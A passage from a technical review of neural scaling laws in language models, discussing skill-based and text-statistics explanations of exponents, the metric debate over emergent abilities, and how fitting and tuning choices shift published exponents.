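Here U is the number of distinct tokens. This formula has one constant fewer than the additive one but fits the measured losses better, with a root-mean-square error of 0.013 nats against 0.027. A version with an adjustable transition between the two limits reduced the error to 0.008. When Xu and colleagues fitted the formulas to the three smaller amounts of text and predicted the losses for the largest, the errors were 0.015 for the skill formula, 0.031 for the additive one and 0.006 for the adjustable version. These results are good evidence that model size and data interact in roughly the way the skill model describes, though theories without discrete skills could predict a similar interaction.

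### When the test needs different skills

The skill model also explains how test loss can follow a different curve from training loss. Suppose the training text requires the k-th skill with a frequency proportional to k^−1.5, so that a = 0.5. A test requires the same skills, in the same order of frequency, but gives the rare ones more weight, with frequencies proportional to k^−1.25. Training alone determines the order of learning, so a model with n skills has learned the n that are most frequent in the training text. Its reducible training loss is proportional to n^−0.5 and its reducible test loss to n^−0.25.

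| Skills learned | Reducible training loss | Reducible test loss | Loss on a test of skill 5,000 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 56% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 32% | 0% |

Halving the reducible training loss takes four times as many skills, while halving the reducible test loss takes sixteen times as many. The curve for a test of a single skill has no slope, only a step at the point where the model learns that skill. A test that needs a handful of skills from different parts of the list would have several smaller steps.

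Where the step occurs depends on the training data. If a developer added enough relevant text to move skill 5,000 up to position 500, a model with a tenth of the parameters could learn it, even with the same test and loss function.

Some people who train language models make a similar argument about web text. Developers used web text because it was plentiful, although few of them wanted a program that predicts random web pages. While models are weak, better prediction of web pages comes with better mathematics and coding, because all three depend on basic grammar and general knowledge. Later, much of the further improvement in prediction comes from learning details such as the habits of particular forums and celebrity news, and very little comes from advanced mathematics, which is rare on the web. The wanted abilities keep improving as loss falls, but each further reduction in loss improves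 them less. Smaller models can learn these abilities from text chosen to teach them, which may be one reason recent small models outperform much larger old ones.

This order of skills need not match how hard people find them. A good model may predict a mathematics textbook more easily than a personal blog, because the textbook follows conventions and the blogger's next word is often arbitrary. However, the argument rests mainly on practical experience. The progress of small models cannot confirm it, because architectures and training data have improved together.

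### Predicting the exponent from the text itself

The value of a in the skill model comes from the curve the model is meant to explain, because nobody can yet count skills directly. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, by Francesco Cagnetta, Allan Raventós and colleagues, avoids this problem by predicting the exponent for data from two measurable properties of the text.

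One property is how much a longer context helps. Let Hₙ be the entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it, which is the lowest loss possible with that much context. It falls as n grows, because earlier words narrow down what comes next. The theory assumes that it approaches its limit as a power law:

Hₙ − H_∞ ∝ n^−γ

The other property is how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens fades with the distance between them. For every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, the researchers compared how often they occur n positions apart with how often they would do so by chance. They summarised the whole table of differences by its largest singular value, a measure of the strongest pattern in it, and assumed that this too falls as a power law:

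correlation at distance n ∝ n^−β

Here β describes the text and has nothing to do with the β in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. With P tokens of training text, chance fluctuations in such a table have a size proportional to P^−1/2. A model can learn to use a token n positions back only if the correlation at that distance stands out from the fluctuations. The greatest usable distance, n*, is therefore where the two are equal:

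n*^−β ∝ P^−1/2, so n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

If the model makes good use of everything within this distance, its loss is close to the entropy with n* tokens of context:

L − H_∞ ∝ n*^−γ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

More training text lowers the loss by letting the model use context from further back. The exponent for data is γ/(2β), and neither γ nor β comes from fitting the scaling curve.

The researchers measured both on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

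| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent, γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent, β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent for data, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On WikiText, doubling the usable distance takes about 3.7 times as much text and lowers the reducible loss by 17%.

Measuring γ requires language models, since no collection of text is large enough to count what follows every possible sequence of ten or twenty tokens. The researchers used the loss of a trained model with n tokens of context as an upper bound on Hₙ, and fitted γ where more data had stopped improving the bound. The "no free parameters" prediction is therefore not entirely independent of how models learn. But several kinds of model, including some that were not transformers, gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text.

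#### How the prediction fared

To test the theory, the researchers trained transformers from scratch on increasing amounts of each text. They plotted the loss against the amount of data separately for each context length n. The curves were far apart because a model needs more data to use a longer context. Under the theory, they should coincide after dividing the amount of data by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ, and they did so closely. For most models, the match became visibly worse when the researchers moved β outside its error range. For a LLaMA-style model trained on TinyStories, however, the curves matched better with a β of 0.6 to 0.7 than with the measured 0.88.

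The overall loss also fell at about the predicted rate. Measured and predicted exponents agreed within their error ranges in fits that used up to the first 10 of 12 points on TinyStories and all 8 on WikiText. The theory predicts that the loss will depart from this rate once the usable distance approaches the longest context the model can read.

The theory assumes that models quickly make good use of the context within reach, which needs separate evidence. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the loss approached its limit faster than the overall loss fell, as the theory requires. The researchers expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and simple counting models. They think many deep network designs may share an exponent for a given text and differ only in their coefficients, which fits what Hestness and colleagues saw.

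These results cover a small range. Model size and compute were not limiting, and the usable distance reached only a few tens of tokens, while current models process more than 100,000 at a time. On WikiText, the correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond that, and the prediction uses only the first. The theory implies that the exponent should change once a model has enough training text to use tokens further back.

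### Evidence about data more than about the loss function

Almost all of this work varies the data, or assumes something about them, and keeps the loss function fixed. The experiments on TinyStories and WikiText used cross-entropy throughout. In the skill model, it matters only that each skill lowers the loss by some amount, and several assumptions about that amount give the same or nearly the same exponent. Hutter likewise found that most other loss functions would change his learner's error only by a constant factor.

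The closest thing to a direct test is a comparison of two speech models by Hestness and colleagues. One used ordinary cross-entropy on the output characters, and the other used a loss that sums the probabilities of all the ways to align a transcript with the recording. Both had an exponent of 0.299, to within 1%. The architectures also differed, so two effects could have cancelled out, but the simplest reading is that neither change affected the slope.

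Supporters of this view attribute the curve to the objective, but their evidence mostly concerns the data over which training averages the loss. Liu and Gore give the loss function and softmax a prominent role in their rival account. They also point out that many of the mathematical theories linking exponents to data are based on linear or nearly linear models trained with squared error, and that the connection to real language models is not well established.

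### Data-dependent or fixed exponents

The predicted exponent for WikiText is 0.14, much smaller than Liu and Gore's fixed one third. With ten times as much text, an exponent of 0.14 leaves 72% of the data-dependent part of the loss, while one third leaves 46%. Both exponents could be right, because Liu and Gore claim fixed exponents only for later training and note that the predicted 0.14 to 0.19 agrees with how language models behave early on.

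The theories also describe different limits. The theory based on text statistics describes how well a model can do with a given amount of text, when further training no longer helps. The one-third law is about training time, and extends to data only if training never repeats text. Liu and Gore therefore argue that once a dataset is large and varied enough, more training steps on the same text could keep lowering the loss. Under the theory based on text statistics, a model cannot learn a correlation by repeating text that is too short to show it.

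Results from repeated text seem to favour the smaller exponents. In the best-fitting formula of Xu and colleagues, loss falls with the amount of distinct text with an exponent of 0.125 for very large models. But the same fit puts the irreducible loss at 0.31 nats per token, compared with 1.69 in the fit of Hoffmann and colleagues. The lower the irreducible loss, the smaller the exponent that fits the same points, so the estimate of 0.125 is fragile. The tests on TinyStories and WikiText have the same problem, because they make the curves coincide by multiplying the whole loss by n^γ, as if the irreducible part were negligible.

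Older results do not settle the matter either, because the exponent depends on the fitting procedure. In their paper on peaked distributions, Liu and colleagues point to exponents of 0.30 and 0.36 in the first figure of Hestness and colleagues as early signs of the one-third law in language modelling. Those values come from translation models of two fixed sizes, scored by the share of wrong tokens and fitted with a constant floor. When Hestness and colleagues let the model grow with the data and fitted no floor, the exponent for the same task was 0.128.

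A reliable estimate of one third for the data exponent would not rule out the skill model, which predicts exactly that value when a = 0.5. The skill model would then predict a parameter exponent of 0.5, whereas Liu and Gore predict one third for parameters too. When they fitted the Farseer models without fixing the exponents, both came out near one third, which counts against the simple skill model. However, their formula added the effects of parameters and data, and in the skill model those effects do not simply add.

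*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* acknowledges experiments in which models trained on random walks over graphs showed power-law scaling, although the data had no explicit power-law structure. These results refute the claim that power-law scaling requires power-law data, but they leave open whether the data determine the exponent for real text.

The agreement between Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer is similarly limited as evidence, because all three families learned from large, general mixtures of text. These mixtures may have similar statistics, so a theory based on data could also predict similar exponents. A decisive experiment would train one architecture on two texts with clearly different values of γ/(2β), using each text once and continuing well into the stage where predictions are peaked. The reducible losses would end up with the same slope if exponents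 are fixed, but not if the data-based theories are right. TinyStories and WikiText would make a poor pair, because their predicted exponents differ by only 0.04, less than twice the combined error.

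## The view that the metric sets the shape

Some scaling curves stay near the level of guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then climb steeply, unlike a power law. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases. It defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of short sums, scores were close to zero until they jumped at 13 billion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-3 models and at 68 billion for Google's LaMDA models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did far better.

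In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. When they scored the same answers by a different rule, the jump often became a gradual rise. They do not deny that real jumps can occur.

### How exact match delays the rise

Exact match gives an answer one point if every token is right and nothing otherwise. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets all K tokens of an answer right with probability p^K, and the average number of wrong tokens is K(1 − p). For answers of ten tokens:

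| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token (nats) | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3.0 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.74 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.70 to 0.90 removes two errors per answer and adds 32 points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.97 removes only 0.7 errors but adds 39 points. A model that gets 70% of its tokens right therefore looks almost incapable of the task under exact match, although it has already made much of the progress needed to do it.

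Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that token errors are not independent of each other. Some questions are also harder than others. Suppose the chance of getting each token right is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.5 on the rest. The average is 0.70, but the exact-match score on ten-token answers is 0.17, compared with 0.03 if the chance were 0.70 on every question. Uneven difficulty therefore makes the rise start earlier and look less abrupt.

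The formula explains a late rise better than a sudden one. Between the top and bottom rows of the table, the loss per token falls by a factor of 12. If this loss fell with the one-third exponent that Liu and Gore propose for pretraining loss, that drop would require a model about 1,600 times larger. The loss on these answers would need an exponent slightly above 1 for the whole rise to happen within a tenfold increase in size. A jump that abrupt therefore requires unusually fast progress on the task as well as a strict metric.

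### The evidence from GPT-3 and BIG-Bench

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and the improvement became gradual.

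They also found that the small models' scores of zero came partly from small test sets. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will get every question wrong on about nine in ten 100-question tests. With more questions, every model scored above chance, and accuracy fell as answers got longer, roughly as p^K predicts. However, the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so results from only four models could not have revealed a sudden change between those two sizes.

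The broader evidence comes from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many contributors. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed any sign of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that a member of Wei's team had compiled by hand, more than 92% of the cases were measured with exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the tests use those two metrics.

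The count of five metrics also depends on the test for a jump. The study divided the total change in score by a typical change between neighbouring model sizes. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total change is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the result is 8.5. This is below the study's threshold, even though the last step looks like a jump.

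Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported them. A series of networks that compress and reconstruct pictures improved smoothly when scored by average error. When the researchers instead counted the pictures whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. This shows that a metric can create a jump, though not that it created any particular jump in language models.

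Wei and colleagues had already considered the metric as an explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the cross-entropy of the LaMDA models improved at sizes where the usual score was flat. But on three tasks, jumps remained under metrics that give partial credit for overlapping words, so they concluded that strict scoring did not fully explain the jumps. Simulations by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo weaken that argument, because two of the partial-credit metrics, BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, also change sharply when the error rate per token changes slightly. Wei and colleagues also found that on three tasks where models write out an answer, the cross-entropy curve itself bent at the size where the score began to rise sharply, and this result is harder to dismiss.

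### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict

In a multiple-choice test, the evaluator typically marks a question correct if the model gives the right answer a higher probability than any other listed answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the calculation of this score step by step to find where its link with compute weakens. In an invented example with four listed answers, two models both give most of their probability to text that is not on the list.

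| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Loss on the right answer (nats) | 3.91 | 2.30 |
| Probabilities of the wrong answers | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.15, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Right answer's share of the four | 40% | 37% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Marked correct | Yes | No |

The larger model gives the right answer a much higher probability, but it gives one wrong answer a higher probability still, so it fails the question. Pretraining loss does not measure this, because it does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong tokens.

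The researchers measured how closely the score on each question followed compute, across five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. Dividing the right answer's probability by the total probability of the listed answers cut that share to 40%, and converting the result to right or wrong reduced it further.

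The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the listed answers. It changes continuously, and LaMDA's jumps had disappeared when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used it. But a smooth metric can still be unpredictable. The Brier score did not restore the correlation with compute, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

In principle, one could also predict the probabilities of the wrong answers. They tended to rise with the probability of the right answer, but varied by several orders of magnitude when that probability was held fixed. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that averaging over questions does not cancel these variations, because a shift in probability between two wrong answers matters only when one is close to becoming more probable than the right answer. But their correlations are for single questions and do not measure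 how predictable a whole benchmark is. Averages over dozens of benchmarks have shown clearer trends.

### The parts of cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is a metric too, and its smooth curve may also combine parts that behave differently. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) splits cross-entropy according to how highly the model ranks the correct token. The error e is the number of tokens the model considers more probable than the correct one, so it is 0 when the correct token ranks first.

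Let pₑ be the share of predictions with error e, and let Qₑ be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct token in those predictions. Let C be the sum of all the Qₑ, and let qₑ = Qₑ/C, so that the qₑ add up to 1. Then:

cross-entropy = −Σ pₑ ln Qₑ = −Σ pₑ ln pₑ + Σ pₑ ln(pₑ/qₑ) − ln C

The first term on the right is the error-entropy. It is small when the correct token nearly always has the same rank, which is first place in a trained model. The next term, self-alignment, measures the mismatch between how often the correct token has each rank and the share of probability associated with that rank. It is zero when the two agree. The confidence term, ln C, increases as the model gives more probability to correct tokens across the ranks. It is subtracted, so more confidence lowers the loss.

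For example, suppose the correct token comes first in 60% of predictions, second in 30% and third in 10%, with typical probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.05. The cross-entropy is 1.00 nats, of which error-entropy contributes 0.90, self-alignment 0.05 and the confidence term 0.05.

Yan and colleagues measured these parts in 32 models from the Qwen, Pythia and GPT-2 families, spanning five orders of magnitude in size. They fitted a power law to each part. The table gives R², the fraction of the variation that the fit accounts for, for all the models combined.

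| Test text | Cross-entropy | Error-entropy | Self-alignment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Web pages | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

They conclude that only error-entropy follows a power law. This would explain why the loss of very large models falls more slowly than a pure power law predicts. Error-entropy makes up about 80 to 90% of the loss in small models, but its share shrinks as models grow because the other parts do not improve with size. If error-entropy keeps halving in the example above while the other parts stay at 0.10, the total loss falls by 45%, then 41%, then 35%.

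That curve is a power law plus a constant. An irreducible loss produces the same shape, so the slowdown alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Error-entropy must also have a floor, since even an ideal predictor could not always rank the correct token first.

The advantage in fit is also small. Within the Pythia and GPT-2 families, cross-entropy fits slightly better than error-entropy on web pages. Self-alignment has an R² of 0.85 to 0.95 within the Qwen family, so it is not just noise. Combining the families adds variation because they differ in training data as well as size.

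Even so, the decomposition shows how much a curve can depend on the metric. In Liu and colleagues' account of peaked distributions, late training mainly spreads the logits further apart. Multiplying every logit by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged, so cross-entropy could keep falling as a power of training time while error-entropy stayed flat.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

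*Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, and some jumps persist under continuous metrics. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They gave the models twelve tests at intervals during training and plotted the scores against pretraining loss. Scores on eight tests improved from the start. On the other four, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores began to rise. These four tests were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

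The results for all three model sizes fell on roughly the same curves, so the thresholds correspond to a level of loss rather than a number of parameters. The value of 2.2 applies only to this training text and tokeniser.

Du and colleagues tested whether the metric was responsible for the threshold by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the right answer, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they argue that this was not progress on the task. With four options that are equally often correct, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option a probability of one quarter scores 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so only scores below 0.75 count as better than guessing.

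They apply the same argument to the LaMDA results of Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. By their estimate, only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance on the four tasks, while the smaller models had only moved towards chance level. This estimate depends on their guess about how the published Brier scores were scaled.

Du and colleagues tried continuous metrics only on the two multiple-choice exams, so they have not shown that the threshold for word problems still appears with such metrics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) offers another reply to this view by reporting simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

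#### The effect of the random seed

A random seed determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. Most scaling curves have one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition with 200 seeds at each size. The numbers had at most 35 digits in training and 40 in the test. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that did well on the longer numbers and one that did badly.

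To check whether exact match had caused the split, the researchers scored each answer by the largest loss on any of its tokens. The two clusters remained under this measure, which changes continuously. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. With a single run per size, a researcher could see a sudden jump or a steady rise depending on the seed, even with the same data and training settings.

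Whether a model could succeed at all also changed sharply with size. No run succeeded with fewer than three layers or, in the tests of width, fewer than two attention heads per layer, and some runs succeeded at exactly those sizes. But most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so the jump in a typical curve came at a larger size than the task required.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in language models. They took Qwen2.5 models, replaced the final attention layer and output layer with random values, and trained them further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture:

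| Parameters | MMLU share of the training data | Results across 80 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Most near zero |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | Some near zero, others at or above 25% |
| 0.5 billion | More than 20% | All around or above 25% |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | All around or above 25% |

With the loss function unchanged, using a larger model and changing the data mixture had much the same effect on whether runs succeeded. For the smaller model trained on 10% MMLU, the split remained in the loss on the MMLU answers, but the loss on the training data formed a single smooth cluster.

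These jumps do not necessarily reflect new knowledge. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score near zero means that a model failed to give a valid answer. The main difference between the clusters was whether a run had learned the multiple-choice format. Learning the format may also explain the MMLU threshold that Du and colleagues found. If so, changing the metric would not remove the jump.

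A third experiment did involve a more general rule. Small models learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler, wrong one. When the training data also included enough sentences that favoured the correct rule, three-layer models mostly scored around 70% on new sentences. Increasing the size to six layers made the models more consistent. Most then applied the correct rule almost perfectly, but some applied the wrong rule just as consistently.

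### What a metric effect implies about the objective

If a jump disappears when the same models' answers are scored with another metric, the jump is not evidence that larger models suddenly learned something new, or that the training objective began to reward the ability only at a certain size. But the curve under the new metric still has a slope, which may depend on the objective.

A strict metric can magnify the effect of the training data. Suppose two model families both start with a 0.70 chance of getting each token right in a ten-token answer, but one learned from text with more examples of the task. A tenfold increase in size raises that chance to 0.90 in the family with more examples and to 0.80 in the other. Their exact-match scores both start at 0.03 and rise to 0.35 and 0.11, respectively. The difference in training data causes this gap, but exact match widens it enough that one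 curve looks emergent and the other nearly flat.

The metric can also be part of the training objective. In reinforcement learning, developers may reward a model only when its whole answer is correct. How much the model then appears to improve can depend on whether they score one attempt or the best of sixteen.

A flat stretch is equally weak evidence against an objective. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, when given one example. Its developers suggested that its architecture or its next-token loss function might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Wei and colleagues note that Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without such a change in architecture. A model trained on next-token prediction can therefore gain the ability,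 but the loss function may still matter, because a different one might have produced the ability in a much smaller model.

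## The view that fitted curves depend too much on the set-up

A formula can fit a series of training runs closely without showing much about why the curve has its shape. Sceptics point out that the fit depends on which parameters researchers count, how thoroughly they tune each model, which text they use to measure the loss and which constants they include in the formula. If these choices can change an exponent as much as new training data would, a difference between two published exponents is weak evidence about the objective.

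### Predictable averages and unpredictable tasks

Some of the sceptics' best evidence comes from a study that reached a more hopeful conclusion. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text: C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They wanted to predict scores on downstream tasks, which are tests other than predicting held-out training text. One formula gave the loss L from the compute and the number of tokens per parameter. A second turned that loss into an average share of wrong answers:

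error = ε − k·e^(−γL)

When the loss is high, the exponential is close to zero, so the error is near its ceiling, ε. As the loss falls, the subtracted term grows and the error drops. Gadre and colleagues predicted the results of models with 6.9 billion parameters from experiments that used about a twentieth as much compute in total. The table shows how far each prediction missed, as a percentage of the actual error rate.

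| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

The average is much easier to predict than results on individual tasks because overestimates on some tasks cancel underestimates on others. But even the prediction of the average was sensitive to which models were fitted. Gadre and colleagues fitted the three constants of the second formula to six models, and when they left out the largest, the prediction error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

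They had also selected the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined all 46. On 18 of them, or 39%, performance followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. The other 28 fell into five groups: performance got worse with scale, changed direction, improved very noisily, showed no trend, or stayed flat before climbing steeply.

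Most of the models behind the 39% figure had fewer than 1.5 billion parameters, so it is not a general success rate. A task that is too hard for all the models tested will show no trend, even if larger models would improve smoothly on it. Lourie, Hu and Cho accept that better measurement could overcome some of the difficulties, but their result shows that a predictable average does not guarantee a predictable trend on any one task.

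Details of the test can matter too. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared results on ten of the tasks with those from another project that had trained models on some of the same text. On Commonsense QA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy changed direction in one project and improved steadily in the other. The projects used different numbers of answer options, different prompts and different architectures. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second project's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range.

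#### A ranking that reversed

The choice of validation text, the held-out text used to compute the loss, can change which training data look better. Lourie, Hu and Cho plotted scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, against loss on C4. Models trained on RedPajama reached good scores at a higher loss than models trained on C4, so RedPajama looked better. When they plotted the scores against loss on code in 100 programming languages instead, C4 looked better.

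Both plots show the same models with the same CoQA scores. The plots probably differ because RedPajama contains much more code than C4, which is mostly English prose. A model trained on RedPajama therefore has a lower loss on code than its general ability would suggest. A C4 model has to be larger or better trained to match that loss, so it does better on CoQA. Someone who saw only one plot could easily credit the training text with an advantage that came from the choice of text used to measure loss.

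### Why two studies disagreed about model size

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the compute-optimal model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at 0.50. With a hundred times as much compute, the optimal model would be about 29 times as large under the first rule and 10 times as large under the second. The first rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, which in hindsight had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the exponents differed because Kaplan and colleagues had not matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run.

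Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this with over 900 training runs on two collections of web text. They first imitated the original set-up of Kaplan and colleagues, whose exponent was 0.88, or 0.73 after a correction for batch size. They then changed one part of the set-up after another.

| Set-up | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
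|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Output layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warm-up also shortened for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay also matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimiser settings tuned for each size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The output layer produces a score for every possible next token. Leaving it out understates the compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest, which distorts the slope of the fitted curve.

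Warm-up is the opening stretch of training, when the learning rate rises from a low value. Kaplan and colleagues made it last about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Small models would have done best with less training than that, but they had to continue to get past the warm-up. At low compute budgets this favoured very small models trained on extra text, which made the best model size seem to grow too quickly with compute. The fixed batch of about half a million tokens caused a related problem, since a small model with a small budget took only a few hundred training steps.

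Matching the learning-rate decay to each run lowered the exponent by only 0.03, so the explanation Hoffmann and colleagues suggested accounts for little of the gap. Together, the changes lowered the exponent from about 0.85 to 0.50, though none of them involved the loss function or the training text. At every step, the two text collections gave exponents within 0.03 of each other.

#### The effect of counting alone

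Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, explained most of the gap between 0.73 and 0.50 with algebra. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the best split of a fixed amount of compute keeps the model-size term A/N^α and the data term B/D^β in a constant ratio. Therefore N^α ∝ D^β. Since D = C/(6N):

N^(α+β) ∝ C^β, so N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

With the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, the exponent is 0.51. Kaplan and colleagues, however, left the embeddings out of N. The number of embedding parameters grows in proportion to the width of the model. If depth grows along with width, the number of all other parameters grows as the width cubed. In the smallest models, nearly all the parameters are embeddings, so the total grows only as the cube root of the N that Kaplan and colleagues counted. The model-size term then falls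 as N^(−α/3), and the exponent for the best size becomes:

β/(α/3 + β) ≈ 0.76

Between these two extremes, the relationship is not a power law. Pearce and Song simulated models over the range of sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had used and fitted a power law anyway. Its exponent was 0.78 with the corrected constants and 0.74 with the original ones. They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

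This episode partly supports the sceptics, because two careful groups published very different exponents for much the same kind of model. But other researchers found the causes and brought the results into agreement, which limits the sceptics' case.

Some errors remain in current practice. A common way to find the best model size is to train several models with equal compute, fit a parabola to their losses and take its lowest point. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that this method gives biased answers even on artificial data without noise, for instance when the exponents for parameters and data differ. They estimate that the bias would waste about $1.4 million of compute on a run the size of Llama 3's largest, a small error compared with the one in the early exponents.

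### How much tuning a scaling law needs

Lourie, Cho and colleagues varied how many combinations of learning rate, batch size and other settings they tried for each size of small model. With 4 combinations, they saw no scaling law, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to fit reliably. With 64, a law became visible but extrapolated poorly. With 256, the law was accurate.

Poor tuning affects small models most. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The chance of finding such a setting in four random tries is therefore 28% for the smaller model and 73% for the larger one. Light tuning tends to raise the small models' losses more, which makes the curve too steep. If a laboratory tuned its models thoroughly on one dataset and reused the same settings on another, the resulting difference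 in slope could look like an effect of the data.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues also tried six ways of counting parameters and obtained a reasonable scaling law with each. This is consistent with Pearce and Song's result, because a formula can predict losses well under several ways of counting even if its exponents depend on which one the researchers chose. Accurate predictions are enough for planning a training run, but they don't explain why the curve has its slope.

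### A false effect of the objective

A missing irreducible term, which may have flattened the language curves of Hestness and colleagues, can create an apparent effect of the objective where none exists. Suppose a laboratory trains one series of models on web text and another on code, and tests each on held-out text of its own kind. Code is more predictable, so its irreducible loss is lower. With x as compute, measured in multiples of the smallest run, the true curves are:

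web text: L = 1.7 + 2x^(−0.1)
code: L = 0.7 + 2x^(−0.1)

| Compute, x | Reducible loss in both series | Total loss on web text | Total loss on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.70 | 2.70 |
| 100 | 1.26 | 2.96 | 1.96 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 2.33 | 1.33 |

The reducible losses are identical, and both fall with an exponent of 0.1. Now suppose the laboratory fits a pure power law, with no irreducible term, to the total losses between x = 1 and x = 100,000. The apparent exponent is the logarithm of the ratio of the losses divided by the logarithm of the ratio of compute:

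web text: ln(3.70/2.33)/ln(100,000) ≈ 0.040
code: ln(2.70/1.33)/ln(100,000) ≈ 0.061

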